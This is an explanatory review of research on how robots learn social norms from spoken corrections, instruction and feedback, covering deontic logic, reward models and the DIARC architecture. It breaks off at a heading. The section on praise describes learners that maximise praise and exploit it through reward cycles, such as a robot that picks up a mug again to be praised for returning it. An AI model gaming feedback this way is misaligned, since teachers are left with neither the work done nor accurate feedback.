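# How Robots Learn Norms from Human Corrections and Spoken Instruction

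## What does it mean to teach a robot a norm by correcting it?

Robots that work in homes, hospitals and care homes share space with people who follow many unwritten rules, such as knocking before entering a bedroom or leaving other people's belongings alone. Researchers in robotics and psychology call these rules norms. One of the most natural ways for a robot to learn them is for people to correct it in ordinary speech while it works, as they would a new colleague. Research on this draws on logic, machine learning, studies of how people teach and, more recently, large language models, which now do the planning for some robots.

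Suppose a home robot is clearing the table after breakfast. It reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has packed a command to stop, a fact about ownership and a hint of a rule into three words. A guest would understand at once. The robot has to settle:

- whether the words were a correction at all, meaning that the speaker wanted to show the robot that its action was wrong, and was not talking to a child reaching for the same mug;
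- what was wrong: touching the mug, moving it, or taking it away with coffee still in it;
- how far the rule reaches, which is its scope: this mug, all of Casey's things, or anything that belongs to somebody;
- whether this speaker may set such a rule;
- what to remember, so that the mug is safe tomorrow without a second reminder.

A robot that is corrected for reaching for a mug has to remember the correction, or it will reach for the mug again the next morning. It also has to avoid applying the correction too broadly, because if it concludes that it may never touch mugs, it will leave half the table uncleared.

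### What counts as a norm

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. They call the degree of compliance *prevalence* and the pressure people put on one another *normative demand*. The definition doesn't require punishment, since a rule that nobody has ever needed to enforce is still a norm.

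In the mug scene, A is taking the mug and C is something like "clearing the table when the mug's owner has not offered it". The robot has direct evidence of demand because somebody just objected. It has almost no evidence of prevalence, because only one person has spoken, once, and everyone else in the house may drink from Casey's mug. Norms can also apply differently to different people, which is why Casey is allowed to pick up the mug even though the robot is not. The entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes norms as rules that mark out what is appropriate or forbidden "for various members in different situations".

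Norms differ from preferences because people demand that others follow them. Many people take milk in their coffee, to use an example from Malle and colleagues, but they do not insist that others do the same. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Casey's fondness for that particular mug is a preference, but the expectation that housemates leave one another's things alone is a norm, and it would apply even if Casey disliked the mug. A correction from someone other than Casey suggests that a norm is involved, because people rarely object on someone else's behalf when only a preference is at stake.

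A task command, such as "Put the plates in the dishwasher," binds one robot on one occasion and lapses once the plates are in. A mere regularity doesn't bind anyone. The mugs in a house may always end up on the shelf by the kettle because that shelf is nearest, and a robot that put them elsewhere would surprise people without wronging them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms, discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, similarly distinguishes empirical expectations, about what people will do, from normative expectations, about what people think one should do. A regularity requires only empirical expectations.

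Norms can require an action, allow it or forbid it, and deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, shows how these categories fit together. The usual method, set out in *Deontic Logic* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes "required" as basic and defines the rest from it. Write O(p) for "it is required that p". Then:

- p is forbidden when O(not p) holds, so that leaving p undone is required;
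- p is allowed when O(not p) does not hold;
- p is optional when neither O(p) nor O(not p) holds.

Every action is then exactly one of required, optional or forbidden, as long as nothing is both required and forbidden. People can also break obligations, unlike physical limits. The robot's arm can lift Casey's mug even if a norm forbids it, so its software has to represent "may not" separately from "cannot".

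The assumption that duties never conflict fails when one person tells a robot to clear everything off the breakfast table and another tells it to leave the mug. Malle and colleagues deal with such conflicts by treating norms as stronger or weaker. English speakers largely agree on how to order phrases from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", and from "suggested" up to "required". The researchers put these strengths on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), and a robot facing a conflict should choose the action whose violations are least serious.

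In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) extended the scale to run from −1 to +1 and treated the robot's own efficiency as another norm on it, with a mild weight such as 0.3. A stronger norm about property would then override clearing the table quickly. The robot is penalized for violations but not rewarded for compliance, because otherwise it could accumulate unlimited reward for the countless prohibitions it is not currently breaking. They had not yet fully tested this design.

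### Three forms in which a robot can hold a norm

Engineers can store the rule about Casey's mug in three main places in the robot's software, and their choice affects what a later correction can change.

One way to represent a norm is as an explicit logical rule, such as "if an object belongs to someone who has not given permission to move it, then moving it is forbidden." In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a robot that keeps a database of such rules alongside its estimates of who owns what. The robot architecture DIARC, from Tufts University, also reasons with explicit rules. People can easily inspect and repair norms in this form, but it is hard to turn loose speech into exact conditions and to link words like "belongs" to something the robot can perceive.

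Another option is a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes that the robot tries to maximise. At each time step t, the robot is in a state s(t), takes an action a(t) and lands in a new state s(t+1), for which it receives a reward R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1)). It chooses actions to maximise the sum of γᵗR over all time steps, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Designers often build R as a weighted sum of features. For example, each item cleared might add 1 point and each disturbance of Casey's mug might subtract 10. A correction then changes a weight or adds a missing feature. In a user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), for instance, people typed corrections to a simulated robot arm to make it do things like keep coffee away from electronics.

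Rewards make trade-offs easy because they put everything on one numerical scale, but they make it hard to recover what kind of rule a number represents. Malle and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that a plain reward function does not distinguish one person's preference from a norm of the whole community. A penalty of 10 could represent a household rule about property or Casey's personal preference about mugs.

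Rules that depend on the past cause further trouble. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a simulated care robot that should give care if, and only if, the person's most recent signal was consent. At each time step the person gave consent with probability 0.1 and withdrew it with the same probability, so at most steps there was no new signal and the correct action depended on an earlier one. The researchers generated 30 runs of correct behaviour, each 30 steps long, and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In every one of 500 trials, a robot acting on the inferred rewards gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted in 30% to 70% of time steps, about as often as if it had acted at random. The reward depended only on the current state and the latest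 action, and the state did not include whether the person's consent was still in force. Temporal logic, which has operators such as "until", can directly express the rule that after consent the robot should give care until the person withdraws consent.

Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the standing wish to the state would fix their example, but argue that designers would need to know beforehand which facts about the past a future norm will depend on, and that this is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Their argument is strong for a robot that only watches, but weaker for one that people talk to, because a correction can name the missing fact ("you have to ask me first"). Their method for inferring logical rules from behaviour could find the consent rule in principle, but they concede that the search would take a long time. The robot would not need that search if a person stated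 the rule.

The third option is to keep the norm as text, which is now common in research on robots whose planning or control relies on a large language model. The sentence "Casey's mug stays put unless Casey says otherwise" goes into the material the model reads before it acts. Anyone who can write a sentence can then add or reverse a norm, and current models respond to the change. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated household robot, including in a home where a family celebrates the Korean Lunar New Year under stated house rules. For 11 episodes, the researchers reversed the rules so that, for example, the robot should serve children before elders. Seven models had passed 57 of the 77 attempts under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those 57 under the reversed ones. This is good evidence that the models followed the text and not habits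 from their training, though it covers only one family's customs.

When a norm is written as text, it is hard to guarantee that the robot will follow it. Across that edition's 100 episodes, the six strongest models in Kim and colleagues' comparison passed between 77% and 87%, while the older GPT-4o passed 37%. Some of the failures were due to poor execution, since the six reached 82% to 92% when the researchers scored only whether the robot attempted a suitable response. Even so, a language model given the rule may move Casey's mug, whereas a planner with a hard logical constraint would never move a mug it recognised as Casey's.

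### Why programmers cannot supply every norm in advance

Even if norms are just rules, installing them all in a robot at the factory would be a large job. Malle and colleagues list in their 2019 paper what a robot with norm competence would need. The robot must connect each kind of norm to its planning. A requirement creates a goal, a permission lets a current goal stand, and a prohibition halts a goal when some step towards it is forbidden. The robot must also recognise its context from the room, the time, the event, and who is present and in what role. It needs estimates of how widely people follow each norm and how strongly they demand it, and a way to settle conflicts between norms. Its norms must also be organised so that it can retrieve only the relevant few, because checking every possible action against every known prohibition would soon overwhelm the computer.

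Norms are so numerous mostly because they depend on context. For the 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes and gave them up to a minute per scene to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46%). The scenes included a beach, a cave and a boardroom, and a more similar set would surely have shared more norms. Still, prohibitions seem to apply in more places than prescriptions do, which makes them better candidates for building into a robot.

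Norms also differ between societies and change over time. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. What people considered appropriate varied with the behaviour, the situation and the society. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Some of the norms built into a household robot at the factory could therefore be out of date after a decade in service.

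A robot could still start with many widely shared norms installed by its manufacturer. *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Mälardalen University's announcement of the survey, describes the similarities between societies as much greater than the differences. But some rules exist only within one family, such as the rule that the blue mug is Casey's, and no survey of societies will contain them.

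Malle and colleagues therefore favoured a hybrid, in which designers install a starting set of legal, moral and social norms and the robot then learns new ones and revises the old. The 2020 paper gives the example of a robot nurse's assistant that starts with the norm "in a patient's room, be quiet". It later learns to answer when the patient asks a question, and to announce itself when it brings medication. Each lesson refines the context and leaves the original norm in place. In 2019 they thought that machines could not yet recognise such contexts. The scores in *LUDIUS* suggest that recognising them is now less of an obstacle, at least in simulation, but robots need local teaching as much as before.

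### Correction, instruction and demonstration

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues sort the signals that human teachers give robots into four main types. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the behaviour or guides the robot's arm through it. In a correction, the teacher responds to a particular error and indicates what would be better. An evaluation grades what the robot did, for example as good or bad, and a ranking puts several attempts in order. Natural language can convey more than one of these signals at once.

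"Don't, that's Casey's!" does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the speaker rejects an action and gives a reason but never says what to do instead. It therefore makes sense to use "correction" more broadly, for anything a person says or does to show a robot that what it did, or was about to do, was wrong. Instruction means telling the robot what to do or which rule to follow, and it can be given before any mistake. "Leave Casey's mug alone when you clear up", said before breakfast, is an instruction. If the speaker says the same words as the robot's gripper closes on the handle, they are both an instruction and a correction.

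Demonstration is a poor way to teach this norm. Malle and colleagues observe that when people obey a prohibition, there is usually no behaviour to see. A robot could watch the family clear the table for a month and notice only that Casey's mug often stayed behind, which might equally mean that Casey drinks slowly. Stating the rule avoids much of this problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that one leading model, in a simulated community with arbitrary rules, completed its task without a violation 90.7% of the time when told the rule and 44.0% of the time when it had to infer the rule from what happened around it.

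A correction can also indicate which part of the robot's knowledge needs repair. In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues distinguish three errors. The robot may have mistaken the context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"), it may lack a norm ("Here, you also have to…"), or it may have given a norm the wrong strength ("It's more important to…"). Casey's housemate could be pointing out any of them. The robot may have no rule about property, or it may have one but have ranked it below keeping the table tidy. It may also have known the rule but taken the mug for a spare, in which case it needs to learn whose mug it is rather than a new norm.

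To correct a robot, someone must first see it make a mistake. A mistake with a mug is tolerable, but one with a patient's medication is much less so. Corrections may also be rarest in the communities that would teach best, since people voice disapproval less often where norms are closely followed. For these reasons, Malle and colleagues proposed teaching the early lessons through a "norm-learning game," played in text or virtual reality, in which the robot proposes a plan and people from the community correct it before the robot acts.

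## How do people teach norms to a robot when they may choose the method?

A robot in a norm-learning game has to propose a plan before anyone can correct it, so it needs some norms to begin with. Malle and colleagues would get these from the community the robot will join. Their 2020 procedure starts with the robot's job, such as nurse's assistant on a ward. Researchers ask community members what one should and should not do in each place the job involves, and they also consult training materials, hospital manuals and staff. The answers go into a "starting norm base", a grid of contexts and actions in which each filled cell holds the strength of a norm. Most cells stay empty, and the robot treats an action as irrelevant in any context where its cell is empty.

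Asking people to list norms brings out only part of what they know. In the listing study described earlier, people listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. Malle and colleagues therefore added a recognition test. They showed 100 people four scenes and 14 actions for each, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. Some participants judged whether one is supposed to do each action there, and others judged whether it is forbidden. People accepted more than 90% of a scene's own prescriptions but only about half of those from other scenes. The scene made much less difference for prohibitions, with acceptance rates staying between 70% and 82%.

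There are norms that nearly everyone recognises but few people think to mention, so an engineer who relied on lists alone would underestimate how widely people share them. The researchers also expect teachers to volunteer prescriptions more readily than prohibitions. If they are right, a robot will hear about many prohibitions only when it proposes to break them.

### Telling the robot what to do, or how it did

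Someone who sees that the robot is about to take Casey's mug could instruct it ("Take the plates") or evaluate its plan ("No, that's bad"). Many learning systems accept only one of these kinds of teaching. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) reports an experiment from the Brown group that let people use either. Participants taught a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and participants either told it what to do or evaluated its proposal. 89.5% of participants used both methods.

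They also switched methods as they taught, in response to how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much evidence they had seen that it was learning. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, describe the same pattern and add another influence, the teacher's developing trust in the robot.

Switching from instruction to evaluation makes sense. An instruction gives the robot a right answer immediately, but the teacher has to work out that answer and learns little about what the robot would have done unaided. An evaluation takes less effort when the robot is mostly right. The switch may also be informative, since a teacher who stops instructing and starts evaluating probably thinks the robot has understood. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) similarly criticizes systems that accept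 only one type of feedback or treat variation in people's teaching as noise, because they may overlook valuable information and learn less well as a result.

The Brown experiment offered only two methods, though, and people in a kitchen have more, including objections that give a reason, such as "Don't, that's Casey's!" *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) concludes that the constrained set-ups common in tests of robots that keep learning are inadequate, because real users teach in a variety of ways. The 89.5% figure is good evidence that people don't stick to one method when they have two, but much weaker evidence about how they would teach if they could say anything.

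### Why praise is not a reward

A robot that accepts evaluations also has to interpret them. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that a robot that treats praise as just another reward to maximise misunderstands what people are doing when they praise and scold.

Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Reward is what an experience is worth in itself, while the value of an action includes everything it leads to. Eating honey is rewarding, and opening the jar has value because there is honey inside. A parent who praises a child for opening the jar is commenting on the value of that step, roughly "you're on the right track". A learner that treats the praise as a reward in itself will keep opening jars to get more praise, whether or not it gets any honey.

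Suppose an owner wants her dog to follow a path to the house and keep out of the flowerbed. She praises each step along the path or back onto it (+0.5) and scolds each step in the flowerbed (−0.5). If the dog doubles back through the flowers, it is scolded twice and then praised four times on its way round, so it earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1 per lap. A dog that gives enough weight to future praise will keep circling and never go indoors. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. Similarly, a robot praised for putting Casey's mug back could pick it up again so that it can put it back again.

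A praise-maximiser also gradually drops a behaviour after the teacher leaves the room, because it no longer receives praise for it. A learner that treats praise as information keeps the behaviour, since the teacher has not taken back what she said earlier.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people adjust their feedback to praise-maximisers and avoid creating such cycles, and found that most did not. In the study, 39 online participants trained virtual dogs. Each participant saw 24 single moves on a nine-tile garden, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses around the six-step lap through the flowerbed. The lap earned a net positive amount from 36 of the 39 participants, and the average was +1.20. Only one person gave feedback suited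 to a praise-maximiser. 92% of participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most did not think that dogs ignore the future.

The participants fell into two large groups of 17. One group praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. The second group seems to have been judging whether the dog was somewhere it was allowed to be, not whether it was making progress on its task. This is a problem for a robot learning norms, because "good" may mean "that was the right thing to do" from one teacher and only "that was permitted" from another.

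In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues replaced the single moves with dogs that learned. They had 180 people each train one dog over ten game days. Some dogs ran an algorithm that inferred the correct actions from the feedback, while others ran standard algorithms that maximised praise. All of them learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred the correct actions went into the house consistently. The dogs that maximised praise exploited it along the way, and their trainers did not cut back on praise to stop them.

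The researchers had also simulated teachers who rewarded the dog only for reaching the house and punished wrong moves. Those teachers succeeded with every type of dog, so the task could be learned, and the difficulty came from how people naturally give feedback. The same contrast appeared when the virtual learner was a child. None of these learners was a robot, but Ho and colleagues describe earlier attempts to have people train artificial agents through reward and punishment as "spectacularly disappointing", for much the same reasons.

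People interpret punishment similarly when they are the ones being punished. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

### One reward function from both kinds of teaching

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) describes an algorithm from the Brown group that estimates a single reward function from both instructions and evaluations. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, a short companion report by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, gives the formulas.

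The robot keeps an estimated reward R(φ(s); w), where φ(s) lists features of the state s, such as the type of room, and w holds their weights. From these rewards it computes Q(s, a), the total reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. It chooses each action with a probability that grows with Q:

π(a | s; w) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all available actions b.

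Each kind of teaching then changes the weights in its own way:

- For an instruction, the teacher names the right action a* in state s. The robot stores the pair and looks for weights that maximise the likelihood of everything it has stored, which is the product of all the π(a* | s; w).
- For an evaluation, the teacher gives a number f for the action a that the robot took. The robot changes the weights to reduce −f · log π(a | s; w). A positive f makes the action more likely, a negative f makes it less likely, and f = 0 changes nothing.

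The robot never adds f to its own rewards, so it gains no reward by seeking praise. This fits how Ho and colleagues think people intend their evaluations.

To see what one update does, suppose a plate, a bowl and Casey's mug are on the table, and the robot will pick up one of them and stop. Each object has its own weight, starting at 0, so Q is the weight and each object has a probability of one third. To make action a more likely, the robot raises a's weight in proportion to 1 − π(a) and lowers the weight of each other action b in proportion to π(b). With a step size of 1, "take the plate" raises the plate's weight by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3. The plate's new probability is e^0.67 / (e^0.67 + 2e^−0.33) = 1.95 / 3.38, or about 58%. From the same starting weights, an evaluation of −1 for reaching for the mug lowers the mug's weight by 2/3 and raises the other two by 1/3.

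| Object | Before | After "take the plate" | After −1 for the mug | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 33% | 58% | 42% | 67% |
| Bowl | 33% | 21% | 42% | 24% |
| Casey's mug | 33% | 21% | 16% | 9% |

The instruction makes the robot avoid the bowl as much as the mug, although nobody objected to the bowl. The evaluation makes it avoid only the mug, but leaves it with no preference between the other two objects. Together they produce the right order, which is a good reason for a robot to accept both. Even then, the robot would take the mug about one time in eleven, because a single correction in this system changes the probability of a choice without ruling it out.

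Under these formulas, the effects of praise and blame also change differently over time. As the plate becomes the robot's usual choice, 1 − π(plate) shrinks towards 0 and further praise or instruction has little effect. As the mug becomes a rare choice, 1 − π(mug) grows towards 1, so scolding the robot for choosing it changes the mug's weight more than the first scolding did.

Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated teachers on a grid of 5 by 10 coloured cells. The robot had to learn which colour marked the goal and which colours were off limits. They repeated each simulation 50 times and measured how often the robot entered forbidden cells and from how many starting cells it reached the goal. Robots whose teachers mixed instruction with evaluation reached the goal reasonably often and very rarely entered forbidden cells. More instruction tended to reduce these violations,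 and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

How the teacher evaluated the robot mattered more. One simulated teacher compared the robot's latest move with the best possible behaviour, regardless of how well the robot had been doing, and penalised any immediate violation. Robots that gave enough weight to future rewards learned well from it. Another teacher scored each move relative to the robot's current habits and considered long-term consequences. Under that teacher, far-sighted robots reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted robots broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch: the robot treated each score as an evaluation of its latest move, while the teacher was scoring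 long-term consequences. But the two teachers differed both in foresight and in whether they considered the robot's current behaviour, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference caused the poor results. This matters because human teachers do take the robot's current behaviour into account.

In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, the robot learned faster and better when simulated teachers could give feedback on which rooms were acceptable without steering it through each one. This is closer to how people state norms, since an instruction like "Stay out of the bedroom" applies to the whole room.

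These results still need to be tested with human teachers. The simulated teachers chose between instruction and evaluation at random, whereas people choose systematically. Hsiung and colleagues hope that this will make people more effective, but it could also make them less effective, for instance if they stop instructing a robot that seems competent before it has encountered the rarer prohibitions. Later work has used more types of feedback but hasn't settled whether people teach better than the simulations. Metz et al. (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six types of feedback across ten environments and got strong results, but they also simulated the feedback.

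### How visible progress changes the teaching

People can adapt to a learner's competence only as far as they can see it. In another experiment from the 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one virtual dog over eight game days. They had programmed its moves in advance so that it appeared to improve. Participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.93 with its true level. As it got better, they praised its correct steps less but did not stop praising them. A robot that took declining praise as a sign of worsening performance would therefore misinterpret it. The Brown algorithm avoids this mistake because it makes an action more likely after even faint praise.

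A physical robot's progress can be harder to judge. It may update its software after every movement, but the teacher notices only when its behaviour has visibly changed. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and compares when each robot learned with what its teacher could observe. In some of the studies the robot did not learn at all, but its scripted movements, gaze and prompt reactions convinced people that it was learning. They exaggerated their actions and adjusted the timing of their demonstrations to suit it.

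When robots updated only once, after the session had ended, their teachers could not see what the robot had learned from each demonstration. The teachers therefore could not tell which further examples would help, so the robot got less varied data and learned less well. Dallas and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and it compares studies with different robots and tasks, so its evidence for this cause is only suggestive.

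The way a robot moves after a correction may affect what people tell it next. A robot that pulls its arm back from a mug as soon as it hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" looks as if it has understood, whether or not it has stored anything, so the speaker will probably say no more. If the robot also hesitated over the next mug, which belongs to nobody, the speaker could see that it had applied the correction too broadly and tell it so.

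## How can a robot obey a rule it has been told only once?

In the example with the plate, the bowl and the mug, the robot still took Casey's mug about one time in eleven after one instruction and one scolding. People who state a rule usually expect it to be followed from then on. Learning something usable from a single instruction or example is called one-shot learning, and a robot can learn norms this way by storing the rule itself instead of adjusting weights.

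The Tufts robot architecture DIARC is software that joins a robot's speech, vision, reasoning and movement. *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* (Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes these as separate components that run in parallel and send one another logical expressions. A spoken rule has to pass through several of these components before it can stop the robot's arm.

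### How a new word gets a meaning

A robot can follow a rule only as well as it understands the words. In *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that is told, "Pick up the knife by the handle." The robot can recognise a knife but has no entry for the word "handle".

1. The speech recogniser compares the sound with the words it has stored. Nothing is similar enough to "handle", so it saves the recording as a new word and labels it UT1, for "unknown token 1".
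2. The parser works out the grammar. Its dictionary gives each known word a grammatical type and a meaning. The words "by the" need a noun after them, so the parser classes UT1 as a noun and produces the goal pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife)).
3. The vision component looks for a place to grasp on UT1 and fails, because it has no detector for UT1. The robot asks, "But what is a handle?" It cannot pronounce its own label, so it plays back the speaker's recording of the word.
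4. The person answers, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." The recogniser matches the sound to UT1, and the robot stores looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)). The vision component receives every new fact of this form, and from now on it searches for UT1 by combining its existing detectors for knives, for orange and for parts of objects.

When the person repeats the command, the robot picks up the knife by the handle. It got the word's sound and grammatical type from the first sentence and its meaning from the answer. Linking a word to something the robot can perceive or do is called grounding. The researchers acknowledge that the robot has learned only about this knife, since most handles aren't orange.

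The robot can learn an action in much the same way. A person announces a lesson in squatting, tells the robot to raise its hands, crouch, stand up and lower its hands, and then says the lesson is over. The robot stores the sequence as a script, which it can run whenever someone says "squat".

The evidence for both abilities is a pair of uncut videos of two different robots. Scheutz and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% when they repeated the commands, but do not give the number of trials. They argue that testing a random sample of sentences would add little, just as testing a multiplication program on a few numbers adds little to a proof that it is correct. This argument is reasonable for the robot's logic, but a robot in a kitchen is more likely to fail by mishearing a word or misjudging an edge, and only repeated trials could measure how often. A later version from the same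 group, *Recursive Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning* (2018), also relies on a demonstration.

### From a definition to a rule

Learning what a handle is gives the robot something new to look for, whereas norms usually govern things it can already see and do. A robot can grip a knife almost anywhere along its length, for example, but people handing one over are expected to hold the blade and offer the handle. In *Learning Cognitive Affordances for Objects from Natural Language Instruction* (2018), Sarathy, Oosterveld and colleagues taught DIARC this convention with one sentence: "To pass a knife grab the knife by the blade."

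The researchers had given the parser an entry for "to" that joins the two halves of such a sentence into an implication:

implies(pass(self, knife), graspObject(self, partOf(blade, knife)), high)

The last term, "high", stands for a confidence of 0.95. The robot checks that the speaker is on its list of trusted sources, then stores the rule in long-term memory as roughly "if the object is a knife and the task is passing it, grasp the blade."

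To pass a knife, the robot runs a script of smaller steps, such as finding the knife and grasping it. At each step, it retrieves the stored rules about that kind of action, looks for the objects they mention and works out what they require before moving. At the grasping step it finds two rules, because someone has also taught it to pick up knives by the handle. The current task is passing, so the rule about the blade applies.

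Sarathy and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with eight household objects. They taught it 32 rules, showed it ten random scenes and gave 15 commands in each, such as asking it to pass something used for pounding. They then repeated the test with the usual uses reversed, so that a shoe was the best container and a mug was among the worst. The robot chose correctly every time under both sets of rules. The reversal is good evidence that it was following what it had been told rather than built-in knowledge about mugs. But the simulation had no sensor noise, and the researchers expected a perfect score, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The evidence for a physical robot is again a video.

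### What changes when the rule is a prohibition

"Don't" is harder to ground in perception than "handle". Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* that "no" is not a label for any object or event that a robot could perceive. In DIARC, a prohibition can instead get its meaning from its effect on planning. According to the 2019 overview, the component that carries out actions first checks that an action is not forbidden and would not lead to a forbidden state. It then checks practical conditions, such as whether the gripper is empty, before starting the action. It treats the steps inside a script similarly.

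"Never pick up Casey's mug" could therefore become a stored rule that pickUp(self, X) is forbidden whenever X is a mug and belongs to Casey. "Mug" and "belongs to Casey" need grounding, as "handle" did, but "forbidden" needs only the check. To apply the rule to a command, the robot also has to work out which object the speaker means. According to *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), if DIARC can match every phrase in the command to one particular thing, it goes on to moral reasoning without asking for clarification.

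A rule can apply at once in every task, without retraining, because the robot consults its prohibitions whenever it considers an action, whatever the action is for. If someone tells the robot not to pick up a particular mug while it is clearing breakfast, the rule will also stop it from picking up that mug to load the dishwasher in the evening. If someone orders it to fetch the mug anyway, it can cite the rule as its reason for refusing. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, by Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, describes DIARC robots that include their reasons when they reject an instruction.

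How much a rule covers depends on whether it forbids an action or a state. A robot forbidden to pick up a mug can still push it off the table with a cloth. A rule that the mug must stay on the table prevents the robot from pushing it off, carrying it away or removing it on a tray, but the rule works only if the robot can predict where each of its actions will leave the mug.

The three papers describe a mechanism for learning prohibitions, but none reports an experiment in which a person states a prohibition once and the robot then obeys it across several tasks. The overview lists norms among what DIARC can learn from instruction, but its two worked examples are the knife handle and a pair of robots that share software. The rule about passing knives is a norm, but it specifies how to do something rather than forbidding an action.

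A second architecture, ALIA, accepts spoken prohibitions as well as advice. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (Connell, 2019) illustrates it with a video of a small robot forklift. ALIA sets the strength of advice by its wording. Advice with "you could" gets a preference of 0.8, plain advice gets 1, and advice with "you must always" gets 1.2. Before ALIA carries out any command, it runs every routine that someone has told it to run first. Connell doubted that DIARC could be extended to social conventions, but the knife-passing demonstration, published the year before, suggests that DIARC can handle at least simple ones.

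### Learning norms from plain English

Software has to recognise a prohibition in a sentence before it can store it. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that does this for written English, without a robot. The program turns each sentence into a "norm frame" with four slots: the behaviour, the context, how acceptable the behaviour is and how common it is. Acceptability and frequency are separate because a common behaviour, such as cheating, can still be widely condemned. This departs from the definition by Malle and colleagues, under which people must both follow a norm and demand that others follow it.

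The program reads acceptability from a short table of phrases:

| Status of the behaviour | Wording that signals it |
|---|---|
| forbidden | "do not", "cannot", "must not" or "should not" |
| optional | "may" or "can" |
| required | "must", "should" or "ought to", or a bare command such as "Walk in the hallway" |

The program also tracks how strongly the evidence supports each status. Each sentence puts a weight of 0.9 on the status it expresses and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, so after one sentence, support for that status lies between 0.9 and 1. The program accepts a norm when the midpoint of this range is at least 0.9. One sentence is enough because it gives a midpoint of 0.95.

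A single contradiction can make the program stop accepting the rule. Suppose Casey says that the robot must not move the mug and a housemate says that it can. The program multiplies the weights. "Forbidden" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, "optional" gets the same, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 stays uncommitted. The program discards the other 0.81, which represents conflict, and divides by the remaining 0.19. Each status has support of about 0.47, with a midpoint of 0.5, so the program accepts neither. It gives every speaker equal weight, so Casey's ownership of the mug makes no difference. In Olson and Forbus's example about eating on the bus, it gives the driver no more weight than a stranger.

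The researchers tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which describes a behaviour without stating a rule about it. The program found a norm in all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the other 135. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Including counter-examples makes this a proper test, but the researchers wrote or simplified the sentences themselves, and the questions followed a fixed form. The results show that the method works on clear sentences, but not how well it would work on ordinary conversation.

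The program would probably fail to learn a norm from "Don't, that's Casey's!" because every norm frame needs a behaviour, and the speaker never names one. A robot would have to infer the behaviour from what its arm was doing at the time. The program also can't reject a bad norm. Olson and Forbus note that it would accept outdated gender standards or racial stereotypes as readily as table manners.

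### Passing a rule to other robots

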